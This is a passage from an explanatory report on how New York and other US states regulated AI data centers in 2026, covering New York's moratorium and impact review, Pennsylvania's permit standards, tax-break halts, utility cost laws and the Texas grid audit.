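Developers can use the time to work on local approvals. TeraWulf, a data center company, scheduled an open house for 1 December to discuss its proposed project in Lansing, in the Finger Lakes region, according to *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026).

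### Reactions from industry, unions and environmental groups

Hochul presented the order as a way to accept the industry on better terms. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). She also announced a plan to seek repeal of sales tax exemptions for massive data centers, which would require a separate law.

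Opponents of the June bill had warned that a moratorium could discourage investment and send projects and jobs to other states, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026). Applied Digital's decision in South Dakota shows that developers sometimes leave over state policy. But a company that wants to serve customers in New York, or that already has land and a place in the queue there, may choose to wait a year rather than start again elsewhere.

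Thompson Hine's lawyers expected delayed projects to crowd the connection queue once permits resume. They also thought lawsuits were likely, though nobody had filed one when they wrote in July. A developer might argue that it already had a right to build, that the state could not freeze an application under review, or that the governor lacked the power to impose the pause without the legislature. The last argument would not work against the June bill, which the legislature passed, and the bill would matter more if a court struck down the order.

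Construction unions care about the terms of the work as well as the amount. The June bill partly addressed the operating engineers' objection to the February bill by shortening the pause and requiring prevailing wages and apprenticeships afterward. The order contains no wage rule, but it calls for the state's development agency to include labor standards in guidance for local governments.

Environmental groups welcomed the pause but had wanted more. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supports climate legislation, said that data centers pollute, raise electricity bills and bring "limited benefits to working people." Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* emphasized the risk that New Yorkers would pay for fossil fuel plants built to serve data centers that never open. The June bill addresses that risk by letting regulators require insurance, a bond or another financial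 guarantee from large data centers, while the order only requires the state to consider such protections.

### Guidance for towns

The order gave Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, 60 days to publish a Community Investment Framework for towns negotiating with developers. The agency released it on 15 September. It recommends that local governments seek at least $1 million per megawatt (Ward, 2026, *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*). At that minimum, a 60 MW data center would pay $60 million, which a town could spend on schools, child care, housing or water systems, for example.

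The amount is much higher than host communities usually get, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026). The agency's July outline also included transparency standards, under which a developer would publicly report the benefits it receives and its effects on the environment, energy and infrastructure.

The framework gives a small town a starting figure and a model agreement, so the town depends less on what the developer chooses to reveal. But the framework is only guidance, so a town that badly wants the project can accept less money and ask for no reports, and a developer can take its offer to the next town. The June bill's hearing notice would apply to every large data center that needs approval from the environment department.

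### Whether a pause can replace oversight

Writers at the Brookings Institution, a research organization, have argued that a pause does not replace oversight. New York's order gives the argument some support. Data centers already operating in the state continue to use water and power under the old rules, and projects below 50 MW can still go ahead. When the pause ends, the environment department will have to resume processing the waiting applications whether or not the state has adopted better rules.

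Supporters such as Food & Water Watch reply that the pause makes oversight possible by giving the state time to write the rules. The order partly follows this approach. The Department of Public Service must consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, through which data centers could pay in advance for grid improvements and contribute to an insurance pool in case a project closes or never opens. A working group is examining how data centers connect to the grid, and the environment department has 12 months to decide whether its water withdrawal rules need to change.

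All of these tasks can end in a report or a recommendation. The June bill addresses the Brookings objection better because it combines the pause with requirements that would remain in force afterward. The requirements on costs and disclosure do not depend on what a study finds. The pause may be the least important part of the bill, and legislators could have passed the rest without it.

### The impact statement so far

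The Department of Public Service is preparing the impact statement within Energize NY Development, a proceeding on how large electricity users connect to the grid. The utility commission opened the proceeding before the order, partly to support projects that create jobs, according to Mondaq's *New York State Public Service Commission Initiates New Proceeding*. In mid-September the commission issued a draft scope listing the subjects the statement will cover.

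*New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1.com, lists groundwater, farmland, wildlife, noise, public health, energy use and effects on disadvantaged communities among the subjects of the review. The statement would cover the construction and operation of large data centers and compare alternatives, including taking no action.

Environmental groups still consider the scope too narrow. Twenty-four of them asked the commission on 4 November to study all the effects of data centers, "not just those from interconnection reforms," according to an Earthjustice press release on readMedia, *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). They also wanted defined roles for the environment and health departments, since noise and air pollution are outside the commission's expertise.

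Advocates at an October rally went further and said that the plan looks only at whether the grid can handle data centers, but the draft's list of subjects contradicts that. The narrower objection is more convincing, because a study of new connection rules could mention water or noise for each rule without adding up what 12 GW of data centers would do to a region's rivers or air.

Legislators also objected to the comment period, which the commission first set at 30 days, ending on 20 October. Senator Liz Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for 120 days and five public hearings, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). Krueger said that average New Yorkers, if asked about the process, would "look at you like you have three heads." The commission added two weeks, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI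 DATA CENTERS!* (2026).

Under the order, the pause lasts until the statement is final, so every extension delays the developers whose applications are on hold. Opponents of data centers lose nothing by asking for a longer and wider review. The June bill would end its pause on a fixed date, so a slow study would help developers instead.

On 28 October the commission held a technical conference on how to power large new customers. Earthjustice objected that the speakers assumed fossil fuels would supply data centers until 2035 or 2040. On 16 November Earthjustice asked the commission for a second conference, on renewable energy, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026).

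The review was still under way on 1 December, and there was no public sign that the commission had accepted a final scope. To finish by 14 July 2027, the state would have to settle the scope, write a draft, hold a hearing, take comments and publish the final statement and findings in about seven months. Both bills allowed more time for a similar study, with 18 months as the minimum in the February bill and the maximum in the June bill. The pause could easily last longer than a year unless the department keeps the study as narrow as the environmental groups fear.

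### The June bill in December

New York's legislature does not send every bill to the governor immediately. Hughes (2026) reported in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* that the legislature passed more than 750 bills in 2026 and that the data center bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision in early September. Bloomberg Government had reported in June that she had until December to approve it.

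Lawyers at Hodgson Russ predicted in July that Hochul would veto the bill by the end of the year because the order had already imposed a pause. Lawyers cited by Foley & Lardner instead pointed to the precedent of New York City's congestion pricing, which Hochul changed through executive action in 2024 without signing or vetoing a bill. Hochul and legislators could agree to keep the customer class and the hearing requirement but raise the threshold or drop the renewable energy rule for existing data centers.

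If Hochul signs the bill unchanged in December, its pause would last until December 2027, and projects between 20 and 50 MW would have to stop for the first time. Larger projects would also remain under the order, so those with incomplete applications would have to wait until both pauses ended. A veto would leave the order in place, but the bill's hearing notice, wage rules and separate customer class would not take effect unless state agencies adopted something similar.

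On 2 December Gonzalez spoke at a rally for the bill. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted Hochul to sign it.

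## What other states did instead of a pause

Outside New York and New England, most states that acted on data centers between May and December 2026 set conditions and let construction continue. Governors issued standards or halted tax breaks, and legislatures passed laws to make data centers pay their own utility costs. Pause bills in Michigan, North Carolina and South Carolina were still in committee in mid-June. Texas came closest to New York's approach. In August, its governor held up new projects until regulators had audited them.

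Some of the conditions apply to every large data center, while others apply only to developers seeking state benefits such as a tax exemption or a faster permit.

| State | Date in 2026 | Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 27 May | Framework on grid costs, reporting and labor | Depends on laws and agency rules |
| Ohio | 27 May | Halt on new tax exemption requests | Developers seeking the exemption |
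| Utah | 29 May | Order on water, electricity rates and public engagement | State agencies |
| Wyoming | 3 June | Order setting eight principles | State agencies |
| Illinois | 5 June | Two-year halt on new tax incentives | Developers seeking incentives |
| Arizona | 13 June | Three-year halt on new tax incentives | Developers seeking incentives |
| Texas | 3 August | Audit before any project moves forward | Data centers seeking a connection to the main grid |
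| Kentucky | 6 August | Energy plan | Developers |
| Pennsylvania | 18 August | Local approval before state permits | Projects over 25 MW |
| Pennsylvania | 18 August | GRID standards | Developers seeking a faster review or the tax exemption |
| Maryland | 23 September | Task force, public dashboard and ban on secret state deals | Mainly state agencies |

### Frameworks and executive orders

New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat, announced a framework under which data centers would pay for their own grid upgrades and report their energy and water use twice a year. They would also have to hire union labor at prevailing wages and meet standards for agreements with towns, according to ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026).

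An announced framework binds developers only if a law, regulation or permit condition puts it into force. The legislature passed some binding rules in July with A796, which puts large electricity users in their own class of ratepayers. The law also lets a data center reduce the generating capacity it is responsible for by funding energy efficiency and storage for other customers, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026). The idea is that lower peak demand from those customers offsets part of the data center's own demand on the grid.

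The Utah and Wyoming orders, both from Republican governors, instruct state agencies. Utah's Spencer Cox told them to protect the Great Salt Lake, shield ratepayers and require transparent public engagement. Wyoming's Mark Gordon told agencies to coordinate so that data centers would not raise existing customers' rates or threaten water supplies, but his order was also meant to keep the state "competitive in attracting investment," WyoFile (2026) reported. The orders would affect a developer only when an agency applied these principles to a permit or a request for help.

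Kentucky's order requires more of developers. Under the order, issued by Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, they must give the state's energy and environment cabinet a plan for protecting families and existing businesses from electricity costs, according to WKYT's *‘We have to go further’* (2026). Some residents of Mercer County, where developers wanted farmland, said this was not enough. Legislative leaders objected that lasting policy was the legislature's to make, according to the Kentucky Association of Counties' *Beshear issues executive order establishing framework for data centers*.

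### Pennsylvania's two permit tracks

Pennsylvania went further than any of these states without imposing a pause. Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, released the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards on 27 May. The standards were voluntary at first, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Shapiro offered faster permits to developers who met them and asked the legislature to pass a bill making them a condition of the state's sales tax exemption, but it did not. On 18 August, Shapiro imposed the condition by executive order, saying that the Senate's inaction had left "no other option," Power Magazine reported.

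Under one rule in the order, the Department of Environmental Protection will not approve any new permit application for a data center project with a peak demand over 25 MW until the developer shows that the project has all its local zoning and subdivision approvals. Before the order, a developer could get a state permit to move earth and start work while the township was still deciding. *What Shapiro's new data center order does* (Meyer, 2026) quotes the head of the state's township supervisors' association as saying that local officials can feel pressured to approve a project once work has begun.

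The GRID standards are voluntary, but they become binding once a developer signs a consent order, a legal agreement with the department. In return, the department reviews each application as it arrives, even while the township is still considering the project. If a developer does not sign, the department will not begin its review until the project has its local approvals and any water withdrawal or wastewater authorization it needs. It will then withhold the project's permits until it has reviewed all of the applications for them.

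Suppose a township takes six months to approve a 60 MW data center and the state's review takes nine. A developer who signs could have the permit after nine months, while one who refuses would wait at least 15. Meyer writes that a developer on the slower track would have to start over if one document were missing. But under the text of the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), a missing application would delay the other permits without restarting the review.

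The GRID standards require developers to provide the electric capacity their data center needs. At first, 10% of the data center's energy must come from clean, dependable sources in the state, rising to 32% by 2035. Developers must also hold public meetings, tell affected governments the campus's size and electric demand, and limit emissions and water use. They must invest at least $250 million and create at least 50 permanent jobs paying 125% of the average statewide wage. Miller put a typical data center's permanent workforce at 10 to 20, so the jobs requirement may be harder to meet than the investment requirement.

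The order's disclosure terms do not depend on signing. It bars agencies under the governor's control from signing new nondisclosure agreements, but existing agreements remain in force and local governments can still sign new ones. The environmental department must publish a map of every proposed data center it knows about, with current permitting information. The map could correct some rumors, because the department had received applications for only 20 of the more than 100 data centers that developers had reportedly proposed.

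Data centers in operation must also file reports under an existing state law, with the first due on 1 July 2027. The order calls for monthly energy use and the highest daily water demand in each month, so officials will be able to see summer peaks that Utah's annual totals don't show. It does not require the state to publish the reports.

McGuireWoods argues that the local approval rule may work as "a de facto moratorium" in many places, because communities can now block a project before the state acts. That is plausible where residents are hostile, but most large projects already needed local zoning approval. The order puts that approval first, so communities no longer face the pressure of work already under way. It does not stop projects in townships that want them, and a member of Shapiro's staff told a state board that the administration did not want to say there was "nowhere" to build.

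The order also gives the governor little direct control over electricity prices. It cites the independent monitor of PJM, the regional grid operator, who attributed $29.4 billion in charges over four auctions for generating capacity to data centers. But the governor cannot order the state's utility commission to change its rules. Instead, a special counsel will urge the commission to make data centers pay for their connections. The counsel will also urge it to have utilities cut power first, in an emergency, to data centers that have not brought enough new capacity for all of their demand.

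### Pauses on tax breaks

A pause on tax breaks still allows developers to build, but without the tax breaks. Several governors and news reports called such measures a "pause" or "moratorium," so they are easy to confuse with the bills described earlier.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, announced a two-year halt on new data center tax incentives starting on 1 July, citing the legislature's failure to act. In Ohio, Republican Governor Mike DeWine told the state's Tax Credit Authority to stop taking up new exemption requests until legislators had studied the issue. Arizona's three-year halt on new incentives is part of the budget that Democratic Governor Katie Hobbs signed, so ending it early would take another law. None of the three halts was aimed at tax breaks companies already had.

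A Nebraska executive order limits state incentives for data centers but still lets companies build without them. It stops the state from approving data center applications under the ImagiNE Act, Nebraska's main business incentive program, and creates a task force. Governor Jim Pillen, a Republican, described the order more broadly, saying it "formalizes the pause I put on data center development," according to *Data Center Development & Protecting Nebraska Resources* from the Nebraska Governor's Office.

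Losing a tax break can still cost a developer a lot. At Pennsylvania's 6% sales tax, for example, an exemption saves $60 million on $1 billion of servers. Applied Digital's decision in South Dakota showed that such a loss can end a project.

Legislatures also made permanent changes. Oregon barred new data centers from its standard enterprise zone property tax exemptions, and Washington ended one of its sales tax breaks. Indiana kept its incentives but required data centers to reach an agreement with local officials before claiming them. Virginia enacted a tax on the electricity data centers use, which McGuireWoods calls the first of its kind. Unlike the loss of an incentive, that tax affects a data center for as long as it operates.

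### Making data centers pay their own utility costs

Laws on utility costs were the most common alternative to a pause. ION Analytics counted 30 data center laws that states had enacted in 2026 by 14 June, and ten mainly protected residential ratepayers. Another ten concerned grid capacity and planning, but six of those came from Virginia.

Oklahoma's HB 2992, for example, requires every electric utility to keep separate terms and a separate tariff for customers with a peak load of at least 75 MW. A tariff is the published set of prices and conditions under which a utility serves a group of customers. Suppose a utility spends $50 million on lines and a substation for a 100 MW data center. If the data center shares a tariff with factories and shops, their rates can include some of that cost. A separate tariff lets the utility recover the money from the data center or a small group of similar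 customers.

The customer must also agree to terms of at least ten years, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council. This protects other ratepayers if the data center closes early, provided that the contract makes the company keep paying. But power lines and substations can last for decades, so other ratepayers could still have to pay part of the cost after the contract ends unless the tariff recovers most of it early or charges the customer for leaving.

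Alabama's SB 270 covers only data centers of at least 150 MW. The state's utility regulator must check that each data center's contract recovers the added cost of serving it and also benefits other customers. Without the second test, a company could pay only its added costs and contribute nothing toward the existing grid.

Tennessee's HB 1847 makes data centers pay the full cost of the infrastructure they require. Before a utility raises its rates, the bill's unusual disclosure rule also requires it to publish a written finding that data centers did not cause the increase. This will give ratepayers a statement they can challenge, although the utility writes it.

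These laws bind the utilities and the data centers they serve, whether or not a developer wants a tax break. But their size thresholds leave large gaps in coverage. South Dakota's law, which starts at 10 MW, and Virginia's new rules, which start at 25 MW, would cover a 60 MW data center, but Oklahoma's and Alabama's laws would not.

Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act lowered the state's threshold for large customers from 100 MW to 25 MW. It directs the state's utility regulator to consider the costs these customers create when it approves their rates, but doesn't require them to pay those costs in full. Under a separate, voluntary part of the law, projects that meet certain standards get priority in the connection process, and the best-rated ones get a guaranteed 12-month environmental permit review, according to Conduit Street (2026), the blog of the Maryland Association of Counties.

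Nebraska's LB 1010 extends the same principle beyond electricity by requiring data centers to pay for dismantling their facilities and to sign an agreement to benefit the communities they affect. Michigan bills from 2026 would bar local construction permits and grid connections until a developer had signed such an agreement, so a community could hold up the project by refusing to sign.

### The tally at the end of July

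Bernard counted 47 data center measures that state legislatures had enacted or adopted in 2026 by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations on data centers, nine cut existing incentives, and 12 required data collection, a study or a report. The total is higher than ION Analytics' count of 30 partly because it covers six more weeks and includes resolutions.

Only two of the 47 increased incentives. Bernard dates both to April 2025 and cites this as evidence of how far opinion had shifted since then, but ION Analytics dates one of them, West Virginia's HB 4983, to March 2026. The small number of increases is better evidence of that shift than their dates.

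### A second pause in Texas

Texas's legislature did not meet in 2026, so Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, acted through state regulators. On 3 August he directed the Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection through ERCOT. They had to finish the audit before "any data center project moves forward," according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Texas Governor's Office, 2026).

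ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was considering requests for about 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. Data centers made up about 90% of that, or some 427 GW, roughly 35 times the amount waiting in New York. Many of the requests were probably speculative, and an audit could help identify them.

The audit is also a disclosure measure. Regulators must obtain each project's expected annual and peak use of electricity and water, its water sources and cooling technology, its owners, and all state and local subsidies it has received or expects. That covers more than most of the reporting laws legislatures passed in 2026, but the governor's announcement includes no promise to publish the information.

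In response to the directive, ERCOT immediately suspended notices it had planned to send to large customers on 7 August, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). State environmental regulators also stopped approving permits. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers faced possible delays, but that many other projects fell outside the directive. A data center that generates all its own power, for instance, does not need to go through ERCOT's connection process.

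Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that Texas environmental regulators were reviewing permits again by 18 November. Grid connections depend on the governor's data center audit. In August, Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that ERCOT aimed to finish it by December.

Texas can reasonably be counted as the second state to pause data center approvals, because its directive, like New York's order, temporarily held up new approvals without stopping construction that was already approved. New York is using its pause to study the industry's wider effects and consider new rules, while Texas used its pause mainly to check which projects were real and whether the grid could serve them.

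### Plans for 2027

Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, faced pressure for a pause while running for reelection. Several counties had imposed their own pauses or bans, and environmental groups wanted the state to "slam the brakes" on growth, as Azhar (2026) put it in *Maryland Under Pressure as Local Moratoriums Supercharge Opposition to Data Centers*. Instead of a pause, Moore's order of 23 September created a standard review process, a task force to grade projects and a public dashboard to track them. It also banned secret deals between state agencies and developers.

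The order did not satisfy Food & Water Watch, according to *Md. Gov. Moore Skips Data Center Moratorium, Adds Task Force Instead* (2026) in Marcellus Drilling News, a gas industry site hostile to the group. Moore also plans to ask legislators to repeal the state's 2020 sales tax exemption for data centers. In August he said local governments should have the final say on projects. Pennsylvania's order makes state approvals depend on local ones, but Maryland law did not do so at the time, so the counties' association expects to keep pressing the issue in the 2027 session.

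Washington Governor Bob Ferguson, a Democrat, announced a plan on 30 November for what he called the country's most comprehensive data center regulations. Developers would have to pay for the power they use without raising other customers' costs, meet water standards and contribute to the state's clean energy goals. The plan would also ban nondisclosure agreements for state and local agencies and make operators publish their water and energy use, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*. The plan needs the legislature's approval.

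The plan resembles HB 2515, the Washington bill that failed in the Senate earlier in the year. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft lobbied hard against that bill. The governor's public support may improve the new plan's chances, but its sponsors had not finished writing it by 4 December.

Ferguson also wants to end what his office calls the state's last tax break for data centers. Ending it would raise more than $25 million a year. Sundberg notes that Front and Centered, an environmental justice group, found almost $200 million in data center tax breaks reported for 2025. The governor's figure and the roughly $50 million a year from the break that legislators had already ended add up to less than half of that amount. The governor's office did not answer Sundberg's question about the difference.

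Advocates in Washington want a three-year pause on all new data center construction. According to *More regulation, end tax breaks* (Ford, 2026), more than 100 organizations support a complete pause. Ferguson and the bill's sponsors have not endorsed one.

New Mexico legislators plan to introduce a pause bill in 2027. One of them, Democratic Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, discussed the reasons with Davis (2026) in July, in *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session*. In Texas, Abbott pledged to seek laws in the 2027 session that would make the utility commission's cost rules permanent and require data centers to report their electricity and water use every year. But he is leaving office, so the pledge may depend on his successor.

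Ohio voters may get to decide in 2027 on a ballot initiative that would ban data centers needing 25 MW or more, according to McGuireWoods. The ban would permanently block a 60 MW project, whereas the state's current halt on tax exemptions only makes the project more expensive.
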